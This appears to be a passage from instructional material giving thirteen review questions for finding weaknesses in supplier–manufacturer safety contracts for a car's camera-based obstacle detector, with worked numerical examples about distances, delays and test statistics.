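A reviewer can use the following questions to look for weaknesses in a contract. The examples refer to the contract sheet above.

1. **What does the assumption leave out?** The sheet covers stationary vehicles at least 1.5 metres wide. It guarantees nothing about a pedestrian or a parked motorcycle, so the manufacturer needs another contract for those.

2. **Can all the assumptions hold at once, and how often do they?** If they contradict each other, every component satisfies the contract. If they hold for only half of the driving time, the car is unprotected for the other half.

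3. **Which company is responsible for each assumption?** The supplier may expect the car to keep the lens clean, while the manufacturer expects the supplier's software to detect dirt. In that case nobody checks the lens.

4. **How quickly does the car notice that an assumption has failed?** At 15 m/s, the car travels 7.5 metres during the half second that the monitor may take. The safety argument has to cover that distance.

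5. **Do both companies mean the same thing by each number?** Suppose the camera is 1.8 metres behind the front bumper and the supplier measures distance from the camera. On a dry road, the total overestimate rises from 6 to 7.8 metres, which exceeds the 7 metres that the car can tolerate.

6. **What happens when the component reports nothing?** If the guarantee covers only reported distances, a detector that misses every obstacle satisfies it.

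7. **What does the percentage count?** A guarantee for 99.9% of images is much weaker than the sheet's guarantee for 99.9% of approaches.

8. **Who decided which test runs to exclude, and when?** A supplier may discard a failed run because the lens was "probably dirty". If it makes such decisions after seeing the results, it can turn ten violations into none.

9. **Do the tests match the conditions of use?** All the approaches on the sheet took place on a test track. They may include too few vehicle types, backgrounds or sun angles to represent public roads.

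10. **Has somebody proved that the contracts together meet the system requirement?** Each part can pass its own tests while the total error is too large, for instance because nobody added the delay.

11. **Does the evidence belong to the version in the car?** If the supplier compresses the network after the tests, the results describe a different component.

12. **Can the same event defeat the component and its fallback?** Fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

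13. **Which observations would make the companies withdraw the contract?** If the guarantee of 99.9% is true, the chance of five or more violations in 1,000 independent approaches is at most about 0.4%. Without a limit agreed in advance, the companies may explain away each violation as an isolated case.
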